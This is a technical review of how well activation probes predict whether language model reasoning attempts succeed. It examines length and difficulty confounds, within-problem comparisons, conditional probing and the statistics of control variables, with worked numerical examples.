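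The pass rate leaves out the attempt it predicts, so it can differ between attempts at the same problem and is not strictly a question-only score. For problem A, each correct attempt has two successes among the other three, and the wrong attempt has three. The wrong attempt always gets the higher score, so the within-problem AUROC is 0. This result comes from leaving out the predicted attempt, and the right reference for a probe is still 0.5.

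The best baseline depends on the task. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions to logic problems. A baseline of four difficulty measures, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every probe on activations from before the answer on data unlike the training data. For coding agents, which fix software problems over many steps, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found that a difficulty score had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the agents' runs reached 0.62 to 0.63.

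*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* also shows that holding the problem fixed may not be enough. Its runs came from several models, and predicting success from which model produced the run gave a within-problem AUROC of 0.72, better than either predictor. A within-problem comparison should use attempts by the same model with the same settings, or include the model in the baseline.

### What mixed-outcome problems leave out

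Only problems with both correct and wrong attempts can contribute same-problem pairs. Which problems qualify depends partly on the number of attempts. With four attempts, a problem the model solves half the time has an 88 percent chance of producing both outcomes, but one it solves 90 percent of the time has only a 34 percent chance. Results based on a few attempts per problem therefore mainly describe problems of intermediate difficulty.

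The 22 problems Bulut used contain 94 percent of the failures in the collection and 84 percent of the same-problem pairs. The other 106 problems must account for about 140 failures in total, so the model almost always solved them. Leaving them out could matter, because he found the strongest within-problem signals on problems with few failures.

He found them by training a separate probe for each problem, using some of its attempts to predict the others. At token 4, this probe had an AUROC of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 on three problems, which had 18, 49 and 17 failures. The average over all 22 problems was only 0.476, because the problems with the most failures had the most weight and showed no signal. With shuffled labels, the highest AUROC for any problem was between 0.53 and 0.76, so the 0.78 is only slightly above what chance can produce.

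Whether selecting problems with mixed outcomes is a drawback also depends on the application. A probe used to choose among several attempts at a problem only needs to work where some attempts succeed and others fail. Deciding which questions to send to a stronger model requires separating easy problems from hard ones, and a probe that detects only difficulty can do this well.

### Same problem, different lengths

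Attempts at the same problem can still differ in length. On two of Bulut's three problems with strong signals, failures were much shorter than successes, with median lengths of 2,364 versus 15,321 characters on one problem and 1,299 versus 5,168 on the other. The model apparently sometimes answered with little or no reasoning, and the activations differed from the first tokens onward. On the third problem, which had the weakest signal of the three, lengths were similar.

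The short failures also reverse the usual pattern, in which wrong responses are longer. Ranking shorter responses higher would work badly on these two problems, even if it worked well on the whole dataset.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found a stronger within-problem signal that is also related to length. Looped models run the same layers several times for each token. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. The model answered synthetic logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown". The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each response. Kirin excluded responses if an automatic check found an answer in those tokens.

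On a set of 1,164 questions, a question-only baseline again explained much of the pooled result. The probe had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for a baseline that used token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof. Adding the activations to this baseline raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the interval for the gain, from -0.006 to 0.109, includes zero.

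The comparison within questions was clearer. Among 73 held-out pairs of a correct and a wrong response to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74 percent (interval 64 to 83 percent), and the baseline in 52 percent. With every question used for testing in turn, the probe ranked 71 percent of 237 pairs correctly.

In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong response stated its final answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76 percent of these pairs correctly, but only 52 percent of the remaining pairs. Always choosing the response that answers later would rank 78 percent of all the pairs correctly, so the probe did no better than this rule. Kirin suggests that the model may hurry towards wrong answers.

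But these figures do not show that the probe detects only timing. If it did, and ranked the later answer higher in 76 percent of pairs regardless of which answer was correct, it would be right in only 24 percent of the pairs where the correct answer came first, rather than the observed 52 percent. With equal weight on the two kinds of pairs, the probe's accuracy is 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for a score with that constant preference for later answers. The probe's higher accuracy could reflect information about correctness, or timing could be harder to predict when the correct answer comes first. The correct answer came first in only 52 pairs, so the evidence is weak either way.

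The probe also did no better than a simple classifier that used the frequencies of words and short character sequences in the same 48 tokens. The classifier ranked 75 percent of the 73 pairs correctly, and 76 percent of all 237. The signal may therefore consist of differences in wording that are detectable without the model's activations.

Kirin could not establish the result on GSM8K or with a related model. The probe correctly ranked 53 percent of 253 same-problem pairs on GSM8K, and 57 percent of 102 pairs with the related model on the logic questions. Both intervals include 50 percent, the rate expected by chance.

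### Later in the response

Despite the weak results at early positions, a signal could still appear later, once the attempts have diverged. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the last token of complete responses to MATH problems. To control for difficulty, they sampled five responses to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's error scores for correct and wrong responses to the same problem. The table gives the difference in scores, measured in standard deviations, and positive values mean that wrong responses scored higher. The last column converts this difference to an AUROC, assuming that the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups.

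| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Difference | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | -0.30 | 0.42 |

Three of the five models show a moderate signal. The range reported in the study's text for the standard models, 0.55 to 0.83, does not match the values in its table. The negative result for the reasoning model was not significant, and Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the small number of suitable problems.

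These results are compatible with Bulut's, because they come from the end of the response. Yuan and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step of reasoning, but they did not repeat the within-problem comparison at that point. They also did not match responses for length, and activations at the last token encode how long the response is. Length could therefore account for part of the moderate signal.

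Choosing the best of several attempts at the same problem is a practical test of whether a probe can tell correct attempts from incorrect ones, since a score that depends only on the problem would be the same for every attempt. With 12 attempts per problem, Yuan and colleagues' probe selected a correct response 62 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-3B and 70 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 56 and 72 percent for random choice. The most common answer was correct 75 percent of the time for both models. With three attempts, the probe did no better than random choice for either model.

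Intermediate answers may offer a clearer signal. Reasoning models often state an answer, recheck it and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct, using the activations at the end of the passage containing it. They report AUROCs above 0.7, and above 0.9 for the best model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

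One response can contain both correct and wrong intermediate answers, so the data allow a within-problem comparison. But the reported scores are pooled across problems, and Bulut predicts that they would shrink substantially if evaluated within problems or compared with a question-only baseline. A within-problem evaluation would also need to control for each answer's position in the response. If a model usually stops soon after finding the right answer, correct answers come late, and a probe could rank them higher by detecting position alone.

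Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop reasoning once an intermediate answer seemed reliable. This used 24 percent fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. At a similar number of tokens, stopping with the probe was up to 5 percentage points more accurate than stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. The probe is useful here, but a rule that stopped earlier on easy problems might also do better than a fixed number.

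For coding agents, the difference between early and late positions is small but visible. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found a within-task AUROC of about 0.50 after 20,000 tokens, on both easy and hard tasks. At the end of the run, a measure of overlap with the reference solution reached 0.62. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found that activations explained up to 98 percent of the variance in run length but only weakly predicted which runs at the same task would fail. Together, these results suggest that a linear probe can easily recover length even where it recovers little about success.

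### Matching length within a problem

Holding both the problem and length fixed takes four steps:

1. List every pair of a correct and a wrong attempt at the same problem.
2. Keep only pairs of similar length, for example those where the longer response is at most 10 percent longer.
3. Calculate how often the probe scores the correct response higher, and how often length alone would rank the pair correctly.
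4. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole problems, because pairs from the same problem are not independent.

An early probe predicts success before the response's final length is known, but researchers can still use that length to select pairs of attempts for the evaluation.

Few pairs remain after step 2. Suppose the logarithm of length has a standard deviation of 0.5 among attempts at the same problem, so that responses commonly differ by a factor of 1.6 or more. About 11 percent of pairs would then fall within the 10 percent limit if correct and wrong attempts have the same typical length, and about 7 percent if wrong attempts are typically twice as long. Kirin's 73 pairs would shrink to about eight in the first case and five in the second.

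Eight pairs are too few to support a conclusion, because the standard error would be about 18 percentage points even if the pairs were independent. Distinguishing a true AUROC of 0.55 from chance takes around 400 independent pairs after matching, or about 3,600 before matching if matching keeps 11 percent of them.

More attempts per problem help greatly, because the number of pairs of one success and one failure grows with the square of the number of attempts. If the model solves a problem half the time, 5 attempts give 5 pairs on average and 50 attempts give about 610. But many pairs from a few problems are still evidence about only those problems. Extra attempts also add almost no length-matched pairs when the lengths of successes and failures do not overlap, as on a problem where nearly all failures are very short.

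A conditional logit keeps all the same-problem pairs by modelling the effect of length. Suppose the log-odds that an attempt succeeds are

α + βs + γ log L

Here α is the easiness of the problem, s is the probe's score and L is the response's length. If exactly one of two attempts at the problem succeeds, the probability that it is attempt 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−[β(s₁ − s₂) + γ(log L₁ − log L₂)]))

The term α is the same for both attempts and cancels, so the model needs no estimate of the problem's difficulty. A positive β means that, after accounting for length, the probe's score helps predict which attempt succeeded. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* used a conditional logit to control for the problem and which model attempted it, and found that its predictors' scores did not improve the ranking of runs in any configuration.

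Keeping every pair with this formula requires assuming that doubling the length of a response multiplies its odds of success by the same factor for every problem. Bulut's data show why this assumption can fail, since a short response may indicate an efficient solution to one problem and a skipped argument on another. Researchers can allow γ to differ between groups of problems, but with few attempts per problem they cannot estimate a separate γ for each problem.

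## Finding the failing step: probes against a rule based on length

A probe that separates correct from wrong attempts at the same problem does not show where a wrong attempt failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues trained probes to find the point of failure in the reasoning of two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026). Each model attempted almost 36,000 hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them four times. Of the 144,000 attempts per model, the smaller model got 28,699 wrong and the larger one got 24,871 wrong.

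### When a wrong attempt becomes unrecoverable

The researchers divided the reasoning in each wrong attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. They cut the reasoning off after a step, had the model continue from there 8 or 16 times, and recorded how often it reached the correct answer. They did this for about 60 percent of the steps and for the problem alone.

A success rate of zero after one step may be bad luck. If every continuation has a 20 percent chance of success, eight independent continuations all fail 17 percent of the time. For each step, the researchers therefore took the highest success rate at that step or any later one. They counted the attempt as lost from the first step where this value was 0.1 or lower. For example, an attempt might have these results:

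| Continued after step | Successes out of 8 | Highest rate from here on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (problem only) | 4 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The attempt is still recoverable after step 2, because some continuations from step 4 succeed. The failing step is step 6, although the real loss may have happened in step 5, where nobody ran any continuations. This procedure sorts wrong attempts into three types:

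| Type | Definition | Share, 4B | Share, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Lost before the first step | 56% | 53% |
| Lost partway (the study's term is PIT) | Recoverable at first, then lost | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | Recoverable at every tested step | 5% | 9% |

Each continuation had at most 4,096 tokens, while the original attempts had about 16,000. An attempt that needed 6,000 more tokens to recover would therefore count as lost, so the labels may partly depend on length.

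### Correcting the score instead of the activations

Before looking for the failing step, Subhnil and colleagues tested how well a probe could detect wrong answers. Their confidence probe is a small transformer that takes the activations of layers 23 and 24 at one token per step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It also encodes the order of the steps, so its prediction at the final step can use the number of steps directly.

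| AUROC for a correct final answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Probe after removing five variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| Eleven text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features and the probe's score | 0.815 | 0.813 |

For the second row, the researchers corrected the probe's output. They converted its predicted probability p to log-odds, s = log(p / (1 − p)), and subtracted a linear regression on five variables:

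s̃ = s − (a + b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅)

The variables x₁ to x₅ are the length of the reasoning, the problem's difficulty rating, the dataset it came from, the length of the answer, and whether the answer is a number.

Di Cicco instead subtracted a regression from the activations and trained a new probe on the residuals. For a linear probe, the retraining is the only difference between the two methods. If a and b are now the lists of intercepts and slopes for all the activation dimensions, applying the original weights to the residuals gives

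w · h̃ = w · h − (w · a + (w · b)L)

The term in brackets equals the prediction from a regression of the original score on length. Correcting the activations without retraining the probe therefore has the same effect as correcting the score.

If a probe relies only on length, retraining it can give a very different result from correcting its score. Correcting the score leaves every attempt with the same value, so the AUROC falls to 0.5, whereas a retrained probe can use any other signal in the activations. Correcting the score therefore measures how much a particular probe relied on length.

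Correcting the score is sensible for a nonlinear probe like this one. A transformer could recover length from nonlinear information left in residualised activations, or by counting the steps. Subtracting the score predicted by a regression on length removes the linear relation with length, however the probe obtained it, although a nonlinear relation can remain.

The corrected AUROCs are well above chance, so linear relations with the five variables cannot account for the whole score. The study removed all five variables together, so the share of the drop due to length is unknown. The remaining score may still reflect difficulty, because the AUROCs pool attempts at different problems and difficulty ratings only roughly measure how hard a problem is for a given model.

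Controls had a larger effect on a comparison between failure types. A wrong attempt counts as missed if the probe gives its answer at least a 50 percent chance of being correct. For the 8B model, the probe missed 81 percent of the attempts lost partway and 47 percent of the near misses. After the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the attempt's highest success rate, the gap between these rates shrank from 35 points to 12. For the 4B model, it shrank from 22 points to 4.

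Dividing the 8B attempts into four bands by their highest success rate left gaps of 34 to 39 points within the bands. Most of the reduction therefore probably comes from the other three variables, one of which is length.

### What the probe adds to text features

The eleven text features include how often sentences check or retract earlier work, the position of the answer, the number of sentences, and their average length. The number of sentences multiplied by their average length is roughly the length of the text, so a probe that beats this baseline must do more than detect length.

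Before evaluating the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided to count a probe as using information in the activations only if its AUROC exceeded that of the best baseline without activations by 0.05. The confidence probe's lead was 0.035 for the 4B model and 0.036 for the 8B model. The intervals for both leads exclude zero, but the probe failed the test because both leads were below 0.05.

The outcome depended on how well the baseline used its features. The table's baseline is a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees. A logistic regression on the same eleven features reached only 0.755 and 0.738. The probe would have passed against that baseline, with leads of 0.059 and 0.071.

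The researchers also ran an incremental test, which measures how much the baseline improves when the probe's score is added as a feature. The AUROC rose by 0.037 for the 4B model and 0.041 for the 8B model, and again both intervals exclude zero, so the score contains some information about correctness that the classifier could not get from the text features. The text features add very little to the probe, since the combination is at most 0.004 better than the probe alone.

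Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why an incremental test can give a different answer from a direct comparison. The two tests calculate different quantities, where B is the baseline's features and h the activations:

- direct comparison: performance(h) − performance(B)
- conditional probing: performance(B and h) − performance(B)

Suppose that word identity determines the part of speech for 90 of 100 words, and a layer's activations encode the part of speech of only the other ten. A probe on the activations alone does much worse than a baseline that uses word identity. But a probe that receives both can label all 100 words correctly, so the activations add information that word identity doesn't provide.

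This changed some of Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions about real models. In RoBERTa, an early language model, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. But when the probe also received the word embeddings that enter the first layer, the information missing from those embeddings persisted into deeper layers. In ELMo, an older model, the first of two layers gave the probe 0.04 bits more information about coarse parts of speech than the second when each layer was probed alone, but only 0.02 bits more when the probe also received the embeddings.

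The incremental test by Subhnil and colleagues is a limited form of conditional probing, because it gives the baseline a single score from a trained probe instead of the activations. This can understate what the activations add, since the score reflects only the signals the probe learned to use. Full conditional probing trains on the baseline features and activations together, so it could find other signals, but the activations have thousands of dimensions, so it needs enough data to avoid fitting noise.

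Kirin ran tests of this fuller kind. On GSM8K, using the text before the final-answer line, a baseline of length and token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.731, and the activations had 0.745, only 0.014 higher. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.797, a gain of 0.066 over the baseline (interval 0.021 to 0.112).

The labels in that test depended heavily on the 224-token limit. On other GSM8K problems, 60.6 percent of answers were correct at this limit, compared with 94.2 percent of gradable answers at double the limit. Some of the gain may therefore reflect which responses finished in time.

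The gain from adding activations also depends on what the baseline contains. On 599 logic questions, Kirin found that activations added 0.095 to a baseline that included length and token probabilities. When the baseline also included the number of proof steps and the prompt length, the gain was 0.032, with an interval that includes zero.

### Comparing steps at the same relative position

Most failing steps come late in the reasoning. In half of the attempts lost partway, the failing step comes after the first 70 percent of the steps for the 4B model and the first 75 percent for the 8B model. Any quantity that changes steadily during the reasoning will therefore differ between failing steps and other steps.

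Relative position is t/(L − 1), where t is the step's number and L is the number of steps in the attempt. In attempts at problems that the model also solved at least once, relative position alone distinguished failing steps from others with an AUROC of 0.69 for the 4B model and 0.74 for the 8B model. The distance between a step's activations and those of correct attempts at the same problem reached only 0.55 and 0.56.

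Subhnil and colleagues controlled for position when they tested whether the confidence probe's prediction drops at the failing step. They compared each failing step with steps from the same attempt whose relative position was within 0.15 of its own. In an attempt with L = 21 and a failing step at t = 14, these are steps 11 to 17, excluding step 14. All the steps in each comparison therefore share the same problem, total length and final outcome.

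| Predicted probability at the failing step, minus other steps | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All other steps | -0.021 | -0.035 |
| Steps at a similar relative position | -0.002 | -0.005 |

Matching removed about 91 percent of the difference for the 4B model and 85 percent for the 8B model. Only the 8B difference still had an interval that excluded zero.

Even that difference could come from position. If the failing step is step 19 of the same attempt, the matched steps are 16, 17, 18 and 20, which come 1.25 steps earlier on average. A probability that declined steadily through the reasoning would be slightly lower at the failing step.

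The matching can also understate a real drop. Suppose the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.5 at step 14 and stays there. Three of the matched steps come before the drop and three after it, so they average 0.6, and the measured difference is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

### The length rule

To judge whether probes could locate the failing step, the researchers compared them with a rule that uses only the number of steps:

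predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

The fraction f is the same for every attempt. The researchers chose it using other problems, to maximise the share of predictions within two steps of the failing step. They scored the probes by the same measure. If f is 0.75 and L is 21, the rule predicts step 15, which counts as correct if the failing step is anywhere from 13 to 17.

Their pointer probe was another small transformer. They trained it on 8,971 attempts that went wrong partway through, to predict the failing step from the activations of the whole attempt. For the 4B model, they trained the probe ten times, using five random seeds for each of two versions of the training objective, and tested it on 2,289 attempts at other problems. It never beat the rule, which located 46.9 percent of the failing steps. With the better version of the objective, the probe located 46.3 percent on average.

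Zero wins in ten runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the interval for the average difference runs from -2.6 to 1.4 percentage points and all ten runs used the same test attempts. For the better version to have its reported average and spread without a win, four of its five runs must have practically tied with the rule and the fifth must have fallen about 3 points short.

Averaging the predictions of the five probes did better, beating the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) with one version of the objective and by 1.7 points (interval -0.7 to 4.0) with the other. Subhnil and colleagues take the first result to mean that the probes use some information beyond length. But the rule assumes the same fraction for short and long attempts. The probes could have beaten it by learning that the fraction varies with length, so a length rule that lets the fraction vary would be a better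 test.

For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe trained to predict the success rate of continuations from each step. Its predicted failing step was the first from which every predicted rate was 0.1 or lower. It located 42.9 percent of the failing steps, compared with 50.3 percent for the length rule, and did worse than the rule with all five seeds. This is weak evidence about the activations, because the probe predicted success rates poorly. Its average error was 0.126, while predicting zero every time would have given 0.109.

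Except possibly for the averaged probes, these probes are no more accurate than counting steps. The activations may still contain information about the failing step. They encode position, and the pointer probe received the whole attempt, so a well-trained probe could at least have reproduced the length rule. The pointer probe did not, which suggests that the training or the data limited its performance.

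One limitation is that the probe always chose the most probable step, while the score accepted any prediction within two steps of the failing one. Suppose the probe assigned a probability of 0.2 to step 5 and 0.16 to each of steps 12 to 16. It would choose step 5, which would count as correct 20 percent of the time, although step 14 would count as correct 80 percent of the time. The training objective spread each target over neighbouring steps, which makes isolated peaks less likely but does not rule them out.

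The activations were also misaligned. Because of an error in the stored token positions, the probes received activations from up to 512 tokens before the end of a step, and for about half of the attempts, the activations for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels were noisy as well. Labels based on 16 continuations per step agreed with a more thorough reference 75 percent of the time, and those based on 8 agreed 64 percent of the time. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the label noise was the more important problem.

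The localisation results compare the pointer probe directly with the length rule. Hewitt and colleagues point out that such comparisons cannot measure what activations add to a baseline. In each run, 32 to 37 percent of the failing steps were located by either the probe or the rule, but not both. Always choosing the better of the two predictions would have located about 64 percent, but no real method could choose perfectly, and two predictors with unrelated errors would also disagree often. A conditional test would train one model on relative position and the number of steps, and another on those variables plus the activations, then compare how well they locate failing steps in new problems.

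## What a smaller gap can mean

The same probe can lose most of its score under one length control and very little under another, because the controls hold different things fixed.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it leaves | Cost in data | Population the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residualising activations | The straight-line effect of length on each dimension | Curved effects of length | None | All examples, with a retrained probe |
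| Residualising scores | The straight-line effect of length on one probe's score | Curved effects of length | None | All examples, with the original probe |
| Length bands | Length, to within the width of a band | Length differences inside a band | Pairs from different bands, and bands with only one class | Pairs of similar length |
| Matching | The distribution of length in the two classes | Small differences between matched examples | Every unmatched example | A population where length and label are unrelated |
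| Within-problem pairs | Everything the problem determines | Length, and anything else that varies between attempts | Problems with only one outcome | Problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails |
| Incremental baseline | The variables in the baseline, as well as the baseline can model them | Variables missing from the baseline | None, but small gains need many examples | All examples |

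Changing the population can lower a score by itself. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, predictors that followed a coding agent's run had pooled AUROCs between 0.732 and 0.752, but only 0.498 to 0.542 among runs of the same task, a drop that is not evidence about length.

### Three worked examples

Even when the population stays the same, a fall under a length control does not establish that the probe used length. Three examples show why. In each, S is the probe's score, T is the target property and L is response length, all rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, T is a matter of degree, such as how badly a response goes wrong. The correlation between score and target after controlling for length is

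partial correlation = (r_ST − r_SL · r_TL) / √((1 − r_SL²)(1 − r_TL²))

Suppose first that the score ignores length completely. It correlates with the target at 0.8, and length correlates with the target at 0.6 for unrelated reasons. Score and length then correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, simply because both follow the target. Controlling for length gives

(0.80 − 0.48 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.512 / 0.702 = 0.73

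Controlling for length lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.73, even though the score never used length. The drop is larger when length correlates more strongly with the target. If that correlation were 0.9, the same score's correlation with the target would drop from 0.80 to 0.50.

Now suppose the score uses only length and correlates with it at 0.9. Such a strong dependence is realistic. For example, Merzouk and colleagues predicted the number of remaining tokens for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K with an average error of 32.8, compared with 85.8 for a constant guess. If length still correlates with the target at 0.6, the score correlates with the target at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The numerator of the formula is then 0.54 − 0.54, so the partial correlation is 0.

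In the last example, the score again uses only length, but the researcher's measure of length correlates at 0.9 with the length that matters. The measured length correlates with the score at 0.81 and with the target at 0.54. Controlling for it gives

(0.54 − 0.81 × 0.54) / √((1 − 0.81²)(1 − 0.54²)) = 0.103 / 0.494 = 0.21

A correlation of 0.21 survives, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a signal other than length.

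| Correlation | Score ignores length | Score uses only length | Score uses only length, measured imperfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and target | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Score and measured length | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Target and measured length | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Score and target, controlling for length | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Score and length, controlling for target | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

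A length control uses only the values in the first three rows. These values, 0.54, 0.81 and 0.54, could also come from a score that combines a perfectly measured length with a weak but real signal of the target. The remaining 0.21 would then be real, and no further calculation with these three numbers can distinguish the two cases.

The last row of the table is more informative about whether the score uses length. It reverses the control: the target is held fixed, and the row shows how the score varies with length. The result is 0 for the score that does not depend on length and high for the scores that do, even with the imperfect measure. A researcher can run this check by correlating score and length separately for correct and wrong responses.

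*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* uses a similar check for a different confounder, the ability of the model that produced a run. Its text-based predictors ranked pairs of runs from two models correctly 68 to 69 percent of the time when the weaker model's run had failed, but only 42 percent of the time when the stronger model's had. A predictor that detected how the run was going should beat 50 percent in both cases. Pairs can be split by length in the same way. A probe that depends mainly on length will do well on pairs where the wrong response is longer and worse than chance on pairs where it is shorter.

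The reversed control can also mislead, because the label "wrong" covers both responses with a small error and responses that are badly wrong. If the badly wrong responses are longer and also get worse scores, score and length will correlate among wrong responses even if the probe doesn't measure length.

### Imperfect measures of length

Even an exact token count can measure length with error, because the model's activations might follow a different quantity, such as the number of reasoning steps, the position relative to the expected end, or the logarithm of the count. Suppose they follow the logarithm, and it is normally distributed, with about two thirds of responses between half and double the median length. The raw count then correlates with its own logarithm at only 0.88, so subtracting a regression on the raw count would leave about as much behind as in the last example.

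The remainder shrinks slowly as the measure improves. For a score that uses only length, with the same correlations as before, it is:

| Correlation between measured length and the length that matters | Score and target after the control |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how often this misleads researchers. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to -0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because just 40 percent of the variation in the ratings came from the temperature. They repeated the simulation 10,000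 times, and the correlation was still statistically significant after controlling for the ratings in 92 percent of the runs.

Collecting more data makes this worse, because it reduces random error but not the remainder, which becomes easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations and fairly weak correlations of 0.2, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent would wrongly find an independent effect 25 percent of the time. They assume that 80 percent of the variation in the measures is real. This is a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable. With a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 76 percent.

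They recommend statistical models that explicitly include measurement error. Such models need an estimate of how reliable the length measure is, which is hard to get because nobody knows which version of length the activations encode. A practical substitute is to control for several versions together, such as the token count, its logarithm and the number of steps. If the remaining signal keeps shrinking as better measures are added, it is probably a residual effect of length.

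### Good and bad controls

Controlling for length can be a mistake even when length is measured perfectly. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) work through 17 small causal diagrams and ask whether adding a variable to a regression brings the estimated effect of X on Y closer to the truth in each one. For a probe, X has to be the internal state that the probe is supposed to detect, because the probe's score has no effect on whether an answer is wrong. In the table below, X is a state of confusion early in the response and Y is a wrong answer.

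| Role of length | Example | Effect of controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Causes both X and Y | Length changes the activations, and a token limit makes long responses fail | Removes a false relation |
| Lies between X and Y | Confusion lengthens the response until it hits the limit | Removes a real effect |
| Results from a step between X and Y | Confusion leads to a wrong turn, which causes the error and also adds tokens | Removes part of a real effect |
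| Results from Y | The model reaches a wrong answer, notices that it fails a check and keeps writing | Distorts the size of a real effect |
| Results from two unrelated causes, one linked to X and one to Y | See the example of chatty task descriptions below | Creates a false relation |
| Causes X only | Length changes the activations but has no bearing on errors | Enlarges any bias already present |

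In the case of the wrong turn, length partly reflects the wrong turn, so subtracting it also removes part of what the probe should detect. Length may be mistaken for a harmless nuisance variable here because it does not cause the error.

Controlling for length does less damage when length results from the error itself. Cinelli and colleagues point out that controlling for a consequence of the outcome is still valid for testing whether the supposed cause has any effect at all. If confusion had no effect on errors, it would also be unrelated to the extra writing that errors cause, so controlling for length could not create a relation between confusion and errors.

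A control can do exactly that when it is a collider. The danger is not confined to variables measured late in the process. Suppose a probe detects only how chatty a task description is, while success depends only on how many special cases the task has. Chattiness and special cases are unrelated, so the probe is useless. But both lengthen the prompt, and each correlates with prompt length at 0.6. If the score correlates with chattiness at 0.8 and failure correlates with the number of special cases at 0.8, then score and failure each correlate with prompt length at 0.48 and with each other at 0. Controlling for prompt length gives

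(0 − 0.48 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.48²) = −0.23 / 0.77 = −0.30

Among prompts of equal length, the chattier ones have fewer special cases, so the useless probe now appears to predict success. Cinelli and colleagues use a diagram of this shape to show that a variable's timing alone does not make it safe to control for. Many researchers would nevertheless consider prompt length safe because it is fixed before the model writes anything.

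Controlling for length can also widen a gap. Suppose a probe's score correlates with length at 0.6 and with errors at 0.4, length is unrelated to errors, and the score correlates with errors only because it reflects the problem's difficulty. Removing length raises the correlation with errors to 0.4 / √(1 − 0.36) = 0.5. This helps someone who only wants to predict errors, because length was adding noise to the score. But it also increases the bias from difficulty, which is a problem for someone who wants to know whether the probe detects how an attempt is going.

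Real data may combine several of these cases. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that the correlation between difficulty and the directness of activation paths even changed sign after a length correction. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that choosing controls requires knowing how the variables cause one another.

### Fewer examples and a narrower range

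Matching and banding can lower a score without removing any effect of length. One reason is that they discard training examples, and a probe trained on fewer examples is usually less accurate. Researchers can measure this by training another probe after randomly discarding as many examples from each class as matching or banding removed. Suppose the full training set gives an AUROC of 0.80, a random subset gives 0.74 and a matched subset of the same size gives 0.70, all on the same test responses. Then 0.06 of the fall comes from having less data, and the remaining 0.04 can come from matching on length.

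The gap can also shrink because responses of similar length tend to be similar in other ways. Suppose a score equals 0.8 times a problem's difficulty plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. Over all problems, where difficulty has a standard deviation of 1, score and difficulty correlate at 0.8. If the problems within a length band have only half that spread in difficulty, the correlation is 0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.55. The score still depends on difficulty in the same way, but the correlation is lower because difficulty varies less within the band while the noise stays the same.

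Sometimes the correction itself causes the drop in a probe's performance. Controlling for a variable that determines the label forces a linear probe to chance, as happened with the source dataset in Sahoo and colleagues' work. Fitting the correction's regression on the test data can also push a probe below chance.

### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.70 before matching, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.74, and 0.60 after matching, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.72. The score is no longer significantly above chance, but this does not establish that length explained the original result. The second interval includes 0.70, so the data are also compatible with no fall in the score. Matching may only have left too few responses to measure it precisely.

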